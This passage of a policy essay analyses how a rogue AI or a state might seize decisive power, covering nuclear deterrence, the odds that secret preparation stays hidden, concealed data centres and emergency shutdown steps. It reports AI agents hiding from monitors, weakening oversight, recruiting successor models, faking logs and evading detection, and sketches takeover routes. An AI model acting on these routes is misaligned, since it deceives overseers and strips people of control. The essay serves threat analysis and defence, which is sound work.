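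Only the last route could plausibly produce decisive force from scratch in weeks while rivals see almost nothing, and it depends on the least certain science. Manufacturing gives rivals the most warning. Capturing autonomous forces is harder to classify because most of the time passes while people are still buying the weapons. They can see every purchase and have good reasons for it. The hostile part is short and begins only after they have built the army the AI would capture.

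Rivals could lengthen that route at a moderate cost. An army that kept part of its force crewed and disconnected, like the helicopters Steckler commanded, could still fight after a lockout. The AI would then have to defeat that part in battle as well as lock people out of the rest, so its point of no return would come later. The length of the delay would depend on whether the crewed part was large enough to retake the rest, and commanders would have to decide its size while they were still choosing what to automate.

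## Nuclear-armed states as a constraint on speed

Nuclear arsenals are the best existing example of a force that states keep in human hands and off the internet. They also give rivals their fastest response, because a state can launch within minutes of detecting an attack. Retaliation works mainly as a threat that discourages a power grab, since carrying it out would destroy cities and bases without recovering anything the grabber has taken. A grabber that leaves a rival's missiles working has probably not reached the point of no return, and disabling those missiles could take years.

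### Minutes to respond

A long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. Before it lands, satellites must detect the launch, radars must confirm it, and officers must brief the president, who would have less than ten minutes to decide. Andrew Brown of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies estimates that launching takes two minutes for American land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

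Missile silos don't move, so an attacker knows where to aim. A state can save the missiles in them only by firing before the enemy's warheads land, which strategists call launch on warning. The obvious danger is a false alarm. One night around 1980, a caller told the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that hundreds of missiles were on their way. A second call corrected this about a minute before he planned to ring the president. American policy allows launch on warning, but officials have historically preferred to wait for a confirmed explosion. Russia and China have moved towards launching sooner.

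An attack could also come too quickly for the defender to launch on warning. Submarines close to the coast can fire missiles on a low, flat path and hit targets 2,000 to 3,000 km inland in about ten minutes. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated in 2006 that Russia's leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to understand the warning and respond. On those figures, the missiles would land before Russia could respond, however good its radars were.

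A state that expects its submarines at sea to survive an attack can wait hours or days to retaliate. Submarines are very hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

The systems that pass on orders have backups too. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The public evidence suggests that Russia's Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, only passes the launch decision to officers in a bunker when the leadership can't be reached, although popular accounts describe it as launching missiles automatically. According to a retired Soviet general, planners briefly considered a fully automatic system but judged the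 risk of accidental nuclear war too great.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that nuclear weapons use old technology and are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that carry launch orders are more exposed, but an attacker who jammed them would mostly delay retaliation rather than prevent it.

### Two to five years to disarm a rival

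A state might use AI to carry out a counterforce strike, destroying a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates that this would take two to five years once a country had a sufficient lead in AI. He thinks only the United States and China could try it. He sets the scenario in the mid-2030s and assumes AI that automates most office work and programming but isn't necessarily superintelligent. Models already finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so the scenario could begin sooner.

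The easiest attack would be a surprise one in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their truck-mounted missiles in garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea, but the attacker would still need several things at once.

| Requirement | Pimpale's estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Beat launch on warning | Possible with existing weapons, after months of preparation | Moving submarines and bombers into place without alerting the target |
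| Find the submarines at sea | 2–4 years | Mass-producing radar and laser satellites and underwater drones |
| Destroy truck-mounted missiles | No separate figure | Easy in their garrisons, hard once they disperse |
| Shoot down whatever survives | 3–5 years | Building interceptors in huge numbers, in plain view |

Several of these projects could run in parallel, so the total time depends on the slowest one. Pimpale says missile defence makes the whole scheme viable, and he estimates it would take three to five years. Two years therefore seems too short, unless the attacker is willing to lose some cities.

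The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors to defend against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage eleven warheads and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all, assuming the shots succeed or fail independently. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Pimpale's alternative is to keep interceptors in orbit and hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads. At any given moment, most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth. If stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, stopping ten fired in quick succession from the same submarine takes 100,000. He estimates the cost at about $20 billion, assuming that a new generation of rockets cuts launch prices to $100 per kilogram and that each interceptor costs $100,000. At today's launch price,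 and at the unit cost the US government estimated for a similar system in 1988, the total would be roughly $250–300 billion. A superpower could pay even that over several years, so the harder problem is probably making 100,000 reliable interceptors on schedule.

The speed of the project depends on how much AI can cut the cost of military hardware. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, puts the reduction at a factor of ten. His example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing. It can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand, because the price mostly covers engineering and testing. But in the accounts he cites from two rocket companies, research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. Even if AI made all of that free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. For costs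 to fall tenfold, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper, which looks much harder without better robots.

### Why leaders might not dare

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why they doubt that AI will make such a strike usable in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in November 2025.

Nobody can rehearse the attack against the real target. A state can't practise sinking every enemy submarine at once, and if it tested its malware on a rival's nuclear command network, the rival might think a war was starting. The attacker would have to rely on simulations built from incomplete knowledge of some of the world's most secret systems.

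Armed forces also absorb technology slowly. Even if the breakthrough came overnight, they would have to test it, rewrite their plans and practise thousands of steps. Winter-Levy thinks this delay would outlast the technical one, though he doesn't estimate its length.

The attack also has to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all ten is about 60%. At 99% each, it rises to about 90%, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine survives to fire back. Lalwani doubts that a president told that an AI had located every Chinese weapon would believe it, or risk the country on it.

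The more an attacker values the prize, the lower the odds of success it needs to justify a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the minimum prize. If a strike succeeds with probability π, and the attacker loses *D* if it fails and *I* in either case, the strike is worth attempting only when the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Leaving out *I*, the prize must be worth more than about 5% of *D* when the chance of success is 95%, and more than 25% when it is 80%.

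Under this formula, a ruler would accept the 95% gamble even if losing the country's cities would be ten times as bad as world domination would be good. Most leaders probably wouldn't reason like that. But the formula assumes that waiting does no harm, and a government that expected its rival to gain the same power soon might accept worse odds.

The same paper argues that a country that loses the race to human-level AI would have no second strike, because the winner would dominate it in every field. This assumes the winner could neutralise the loser's nuclear arsenal, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute.

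There is also a long-running disagreement about what counts as a successful strike. Many academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal is useless, because the remaining 10% would devastate the attacker. US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Planners who think this way might value the ability to carry out a good but imperfect strike, at least to back up threats.

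### Defenders are slow too

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If those states adapt more slowly, a window of vulnerability opens. This happened, at least in part, between the 1960s and 1980s, when the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

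*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a defence paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives reasons to expect slow adaptation. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late this century. A state that discovered in 2032 that its submarines had become visible could not replace them within Pimpale's five years. Pimpale thinks a new submarine would take five to seven years even if AI did nearly all the design work.

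States can take other measures much faster, however, and without advanced AI. Within days or months they can send more submarines to sea, disperse their trucks, put netting over roads and build decoys. Generous and colleagues themselves recommend preparing a variety of weapons that don't share the weaknesses of the present ones, including designs the United States developed but never deployed. Pimpale replies that the leader's AI would find ways round each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent new ones. This is plausible for software, but a plywood decoy is cheaper and quicker to build than a satellite.

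A defender therefore has a good chance of keeping the outcome uncertain during a visible build-up. It is more vulnerable to an advance in software alone, because rivals might not notice if a state suddenly got much better at analysing the satellite images and sonar recordings it already had.

As a quick fix against AI-guided assassination, governments might let more people order a launch, or build systems that fire unless someone keeps cancelling them. Both make an accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch even if the fear were unfounded. Horowitz (2026) similarly expects states that trust they can strike back to be less likely to automate in ways that speed up escalation.

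### Can a state threaten a rogue AI?

A state that tries to disarm another has cities, leaders and an army that the victim can threaten. The victim would usually know who was responsible, because satellites record launches and scientists can analyse the debris. AI might make attackers harder to identify. Generous and colleagues worry about cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that nobody can trace. But if only one country had the technology for a disarming strike, the victim could reasonably guess who had attacked.

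Suppose a rogue AI is running on rented and stolen computers in sixty countries, and it releases an engineered disease. Nuclear-armed submarines would survive and their crews could still fire, but their commanders would have no enemy capital to target. Bombing the data centres would mean attacking dozens of innocent countries, possibly including their own, and the AI might have copies elsewhere. Generous and colleagues conclude that deterrence might make no sense against such an AI, because it may not weigh threats as a government does, and sanctions, legal liability or even force could have little effect on it.

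That conclusion is strongest for an AI that has already secured its own computers and energy. An AI that still depends on people's power stations and chip factories would lose a great deal in a nuclear war, so it would have a reason to avoid provoking one, though not necessarily to give up. A state could also aim its threat at a government that was knowingly sheltering the AI, and that government might then switch off the machines. This works only if the government knows where they are and still controls them.

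States could use nuclear weapons directly against the computers running an AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer examines exploding one at high altitude, where it produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a very large area. One state could do this alone and quickly, without knowing exactly where the AI was running. But the pulse would also hit hospitals, power grids and communications, so a government would need to be nearly certain that the danger was real. Becoming that certain would probably take far longer than the missile's flight.

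### Going round the arsenals

A grabber might avoid the contest. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. American weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because everyone knew the United States wouldn't risk nuclear war over it. A country with a large lead in AI could win a series of regional conflicts without giving any rival sufficient reason to launch. Goldstein and Salib think the losers could still defend their own territory, so this route would bring great influence but not decisive power.

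Persuasion could go further, because so few people control the weapons. The American president alone can authorise their use, and neither Congress nor the generals can overrule a lawful order. An AI that advised the president, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, would need to convince only one person that there was no attack, or that someone else was behind it. Generous and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which language models were more persuasive than people, although shifting a volunteer's opinion is much easier than talking a president out of defending the country. The president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and so little chance to check the advice. If the president waited for explosions before responding, and relied on submarines to retaliate later, other advisers would have time to object.

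Nuclear weapons are less of an obstacle to people seizing power inside a nuclear-armed state than to outsiders. A government can't usefully threaten to bomb its own capital, and whoever wins a coup gains control of the missiles. Foreign states could still threaten the new rulers, but they would rarely risk nuclear war over who governs another country.

Dependence on a foreign AI is slower and harder to counter. Winter-Levy expects arsenals to go on limiting economic pressure, and notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but can't make it give up what it cares about most. North Korea's ability to refuse demands is a poor guide to a country that has willingly let a foreign AI run its banks, ministries and factories, because that country may never face a demand. Over several years, its leaders could lose control without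 any single event that would justify a launch. Their missiles wouldn't help them switch to other systems, though they might still manage it if they had kept some working.

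## How much preparation can stay hidden

An AI that has to disarm a nuclear rival or build a robot industry to seize power needs years of preparation. Those years help rivals only if they can see the preparation. If everything before the final move stays hidden, rivals have no more time to respond to a five-year plan than to a five-week one.

### The odds of discovery

Suppose someone is preparing a power grab, and a rival has a 10% chance of discovering it in any given month. The plan stays hidden for *n* months with probability 0.9^*n*. With three rivals, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability is 0.9^(3*n*).

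| Length of preparation | Still hidden, one watcher | Still hidden, three independent watchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 6 months | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 12 months | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 24 months | 0.08 | 0.0005 |

Rivals also have to discover the plan early enough to respond. If responding takes two months, they have to discover a six-month plan within its first four months. The chance of that is 34% with one watcher and 72% with three.

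The figures for three watchers assume that they work independently. If three companies use the same AI model to read their logs, they will tend to miss the same things. In the worst case, they are no more effective than one watcher, and the chance of a plan staying hidden for six months rises from 0.15 to 0.53. A rogue AI with access to that model could also test beforehand whether the model would detect its plan. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack ran a similar risk when they relied on one of the models involved.

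A blind spot that all the watchers share matters more the longer a plan takes to prepare. Suppose one plan in five uses a method that none of the three can see, and the rest are as easy to discover as before. The chance of staying hidden is then 0.32 after six months and 0.20 after two years, and even a hundred watchers with the same blind spot could not bring it below 0.20. Suppose also that rivals start out thinking there is a 10% chance that somebody is preparing a grab. After two years without detecting anything, they should lower that estimate to less than 0.01% if they have no blind spot, but only to about 2% if they have this one.

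*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a program that looks for the pattern of a training run in a facility's power draw. The program scores every five-minute stretch and adds up the evidence, so it should eventually detect even a run that looks normal most of the time. But some operators could vary the work so that, in 25 of the cases examined, the evidence didn't grow on average, and the program would never flag those runs, however long it monitored them. Disguising the runs this way eliminated 93% of the learning. If an operator made up the loss by running for longer, a month of training would take more than a year.

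### Two weapons programmes that stayed secret

Secret programmes have sometimes lasted far longer than a 10% monthly chance of discovery would suggest. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. About a year later it set up Biopreparat, which officially made drugs and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly voiced its suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

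Biopreparat was founded about 16 years before the defection. If the chance of discovery had been 10% each month, the secret would have lasted that long about once in 600 million tries. The true monthly chance must have been much lower, partly because the same equipment and training serve both vaccines and weapons. Foreign governments detected the accident but spent ten years unable to establish what it meant.

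Iran began centrifuge research in 1985 and started building its enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000. An Iranian opposition group exposed the site in August 2002, and international inspectors first visited in February 2003. The research had stayed out of public view for about 17 years and the plant for about two, though foreign intelligence agencies may have known about either earlier. Centrifuge research fits in a few workshops, but an enrichment plant needs large halls, a lot of construction and many suppliers. Natanz wasn't yet enriching uranium when the group exposed it, so foreign governments still had years to respond.

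An AI project could easily follow the same pattern, with small, unnoticed experiments and then a large construction site. These two cases probably understate how long secrets can last, because nobody can count the programmes that were never found.

### Hiding inside an AI company

A rogue AI may hide most easily inside the company that built it, where it already has computers to run on and may already help to run the monitoring. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argued in August 2026 that agents would probably be able to do this within about six months. She expects them to become capable of a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of a model that keep running on the company's machines without its knowledge. Her argument continues roughly as follows:

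1. The hidden agents interfere with the security and monitoring systems that could expose them.
2. As the company trains more capable models, the agents draw these in and try to make sure that they share the group's aims.
3. The newer models hide the group better and extend it until it controls the company and, through it, any armies that depend on its models.

Cotra was struck by how far the July attack went beyond the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or peeking at the answers. In July, hundreds of agents worked on shared projects that outlasted any one agent's run, and some accepted failing their own task so that others could learn something. She judged that the attack was more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover. She also thought the agents could easily have been stealthier, so the next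 such group might give no clear warning.

If she is right, the monthly chance of discovery would fall over time. Suppose it starts at 10%, and the hidden agents weaken the monitoring so that each month's chance is a fifth lower than the last. The group then has about a 68% chance of surviving six months and about a 60% chance of never being caught. Nearly all of the chance of discovery falls in the first year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, drew on 25 expert interviews for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which describes ways oversight could weaken as AI systems become more capable.

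Several readers thought Cotra had left out steps. One listed ways an AI might finally take power, including new nanotechnology, superhuman persuasion, a sudden robot coup and a biological attack, and thought most would not be available within six months. After Cotra expanded her argument at the end of August, another reader understood the six months to apply only to the first step. On that reading, the timing objection no longer applies, but the claim is more modest, because a hidden group could be in place by early 2027 and still have to wait years for armies to automate.

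Other readers doubted that the agents were really "rogue." They thought that a system trying very hard to finish a task will hide information when that helps, just as it would use a calculator. That fits what happened in July, when the agents were pursuing a test score. But a hidden group that lasted through several generations of models would need a goal that continued after the test, and the attack is weak evidence that agents will acquire one.

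Staying hidden from one model to the next also looks harder than the argument suggests. A new model that didn't share the group's aims might report the group. If each new model had a one in four chance of exposing it, the group would have a 42% chance of staying hidden through three generations. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids this risk by designing its own successor. A weaker group would have to gain influence over training before the next model arrived.

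The group would also need chips. A company that could account for every chip it owned would notice the missing ones, even if the agents hid their messages well. But OpenAI took ten days to find the last running version of a model it was trying to shut down, so at least one leading company could not account for all its chips in the summer of 2026.

The people who run a company might also choose to hide what its AI can do. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it plausible that companies would want secrecy if AI research done by AIs produced extremely powerful systems within a few months. The essay lists the usual reasons to doubt that they could manage it:

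- training may need feedback from a large number of customers
- employees might leak
- foreign spies would probably find out
- satellites can see the data centres

Leaks are less likely when AIs do a company's research, because far fewer people need to know about it. Satellite images can reveal an enormous data centre, but the company may have announced it anyway, and the building looks the same whether it is being used to serve customers or to train the company's next AI.

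### Sabotage depends on seeing the project

States have a stronger motive than anyone to find a rival's secret project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this motive already holds the leading powers in check. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to sabotage the project before it is finished. They describe the possible attacks as a ladder:

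- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or quietly making a training run go badly
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

The case for MAIM relies on sabotage being much easier than defence. No data centre above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spying is also easy, since one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would give spies access to most companies. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a victim may never be sure it was attacked.

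All of this requires rivals to recognise a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often won't. Chips and data centres can be counted, but the decisive advance may be a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model that had cost much less to train than comparable American ones. Progress may also come in bursts that are over before an intelligence agency has understood them. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, often at several sites, so there is a lot to watch. Spying can also cause a crisis itself, because a country can't tell whether a rival's spy is checking on its progress or stealing it.

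The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* makes the same objection and recalls Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch shocked Americans in 1957. A nuclear test was easier for Washington to detect than an AI crossing an important threshold, which produces no comparable evidence. The first Soviet test, in 1949, put radioactive dust into the air, and American aircraft picked it up within days.

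DeepSeek is mixed evidence for the objection. R1 roughly matched the best American models of the time, so it gave China no decisive lead for anyone to miss. But Washington found out about R1 because the company published it, and a project trying to dominate the world would keep its model secret.

False alarms may be as serious a problem as missed bids for dominance. For example, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a dash to superintelligence. Suppose one large project in fifty is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency recognises 90% of real bids but also raises the alarm over 5% of ordinary projects. Only about 27% of its alarms would be genuine, so a government that attacked on every alarm would usually hit an ordinary project.

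The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that leaders might see the evidence and not believe it, or not want to believe it. He also points out that nobody is trying very hard to hide AI projects at present. The threat of sabotage makes secrecy more valuable, so today's visibility is a poor guide to what rivals would see once projects faced that threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this. They list surveillance of rival projects among the hard, open-ended problems, and they don't want states to rely on spying alone. A state that can threaten sabotage can also demand inspections. To protect a facility's secrets, inspectors might one day use an AI that examines its code on site and reports only whether the facility is building a dangerous new model. AI Frontiers replies that such tools don't exist yet and might not until it is too late.

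*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and no known method could find every group of eight worldwide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers must eventually test promising ones at scale. A decisive breakthrough would therefore probably need a large facility at some point, though that facility might look like any other.

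### Finding a secret data centre

Most research on finding hidden data centres assumes that the major powers have signed a treaty and want to catch violations. Rivals trying to detect a secret attempt to seize power might have no treaty and no inspectors, so the findings are closer to a best case for detection.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a facility must be to blend in. The main giveaway is the cooling equipment.

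| Facility | Power | Appearance from outside | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Yes, if nobody disguises it |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Rarely |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

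Cooling towers are common on very large buildings and rare on small ones, so a row of them next to a small building looks odd. The limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners actively hid their facilities, nobody could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

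Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state could probably conceal clusters of 5,000 chips and link them over a network, instead of hiding one large site. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty would make a 100,000-chip project. Even if splitting up the work raised the cost by 30%, a state determined to cheat could afford it.

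A state could also hide its AI chips underwater or in a disused mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but that this would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed. Large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, which are very hard underwater, and the repair visits might give the site away. A data center in a disused mine would be much easier to maintain, but its owner would have to hide the construction, perhaps by passing it off as ordinary mining.

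Both kinds of site need chips, which are easier to track than buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle follow each new one from the factory to its data centre. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures showing that about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

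The pause that Gan modelled is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Gan's much shorter catch-up times apply to a country that cheats with all its computers. A commenter under *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous proof. The group says its uncertainty is substantial and its members had different intuitions.

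The decade depends heavily on how fast a secret project could improve its algorithms. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. If a secret project could keep up that pace alone, in under four years it could train with 1.5% of today's chips what now takes today's entire stock. It would probably be slower, since it would have few researchers and few chips for experiments. But a public breakthrough would help it as much as anyone else, which is why Plan A restricts research on algorithms as well as chips. The same trend makes hiding easier. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years, and satellites start to have trouble detecting projects of about that size.

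Data centres that states declare would be easier to inspect than hidden ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying what happens inside them could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort. One scheme would install monitoring hardware in each data centre and check the results in a facility that both sides trust. But an actor planning to seize power would keep its most important work out of the declared sites.

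For that reason Scher ranks secret data centres as the hardest part of verification, and thinks the best tools against them are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Both could be much stronger. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the fines it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer similar rewards for exposing secret AI projects, with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also have the right to search a suspicious site at short notice. The treaty banning chemical weapons already grants that right, although no member state has ever used it.

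People exposed both Biopreparat and Natanz. A large AI project today also depends on skilled researchers, who can talk or defect, and whose absence from their old jobs can be noticed. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need chips, electricity and only a few technicians, most of whom may not know what the machines are for.

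## From alarm to effective action by labs and governments

Even when labs and governments discover a power grab, they can stall in identifying who or what is responsible, deciding how to respond, or acting. After OpenAI's June alert, for example, the staff who investigated let the agents continue for another week.

### Working out who is responsible

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises on how the US government might handle such an alarm. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of them, in which officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. The players first heard about a cyberattack that had struck vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the country and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that rogue AI agents were behind the attack and were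 spreading through computer systems worldwide.

In the first round, the players struggled because the responses they preferred were incompatible. They wanted to ready forces around Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was behind it.

The game's designers chose the one-week delay, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution takes. Hugging Face waited about as long for an answer and got it partly by luck. An AI that wanted to avoid blame could be much harder to identify, and it might frame a country the victim already distrusted.

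Some steps make sense whoever is responsible, so a government can take them while investigators are still working. The players listed isolating data centres that might be compromised, protecting military communications and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But they doubted that the United States could shut down machines on a large scale, because they didn't know which ones were most exposed and would need help from manufacturers, some of them abroad.

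Governments would need AI companies to help analyse the agents. CNAS (2025) describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a few companies, with the government trying to catch up. If one of those companies had built the suspected AI, it would strongly influence the diagnosis.

### Deciding that it is an emergency

Governments and developers haven't agreed on when to treat a loss of control as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a second RAND study, found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. The safety frameworks that companies publish also differ on how to escalate a risk. The term "loss of control" has no settled definition either. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works and found that some definitions include failures that have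 already happened, while others require something close to superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a loss of control under the loosest definitions but not the strictest.

Even officials who agreed on a definition might reasonably wait for better evidence, because drastic steps do so much harm. A simple rule is to act once the probability that the threat is real exceeds the harm from acting divided by the harm that acting would prevent. Suppose the odds that an alarm reflects a real power grab start at 1 to 1,000, and each day's evidence doubles them. The thresholds below are invented.

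| Step | Worth taking once the probability reaches | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one company's test | 1% | 3.3 days |
| Shut that company's data centres | 10% | 6.8 days |
| Cut power and networks across the country | 50% | 10 days |

If the point of no return came after a week, a government following this rule would suspend the test, then shut the data centres just in time, but it would never reach the national shutdown. An AI that forged evidence could slow the doubling and delay every step.

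Making a shutdown less harmful would speed up the decision to order one. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University recommends preparing food supplies, medicine and backup power for an emergency shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to order one if they expect the harm to be manageable. Gruetzemacher also suggests that such preparation might deter an AI by making it less sure that a takeover would work. In the example, preparations that cut the harm of a national shutdown tenfold would lower the threshold for ordering it to 5%, and the government would act after 5.7 days instead of ten.

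The developer will often have the earliest evidence and the strongest reason to hesitate, because shutting down a system costs a company money and may give its competitors an advantage. Michael Vermeer, who wrote RAND's study of emergency options, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch."

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose AI is making research ten times faster. Evaluators fear that it will soon be able to deceive them and escape, and the safety team asks for a slowdown. The leaders refuse because a less careful rival could build the same thing, and they want to use the AI to solve the safety problems first. Worried employees would tell the government but don't know whom to contact. The AI then far surpasses the best human scientists within a few days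 to a few months.

In the government's response plan, officials halt development within 48 hours, secure the model's weights (the files needed to copy it) and gather experts. Nationalising the industry or reaching an agreement with China would take weeks to years. Two days is quick for a government, but it would use up much of the available time if the AI needed only a few days. The 48 hours start only when officials detect the warning signs, so Wasil and colleagues want government inspectors inside the companies, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and regular interviews with researchers. These measures would mostly speed up detection, while emergency drills and triggers agreed in advance would speed up the decision.

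The argument about a less careful rival has some merit. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. Governments face a similar problem with foreign companies. Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The title quotes the objection that systems built in the United States would still overwhelm a country that restrained its own. This objection is fair against a permanent slowdown but much weaker against an emergency stop, because a company with a rogue AI on its servers has already lost the lead it was protecting.

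### Six ways to stop an AI inside one country

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley et al., October 2026), sets out six increasingly drastic steps the government could take once it has decided to act.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
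| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies, building operator | Many firms must cooperate, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
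| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

They illustrate the problem with a firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the AI gives it false logs. The model's original developer can't switch the AI off because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

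Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies won't act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Cutting power from the grid is also a weak last resort. In two recent incidents, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the large training centres.

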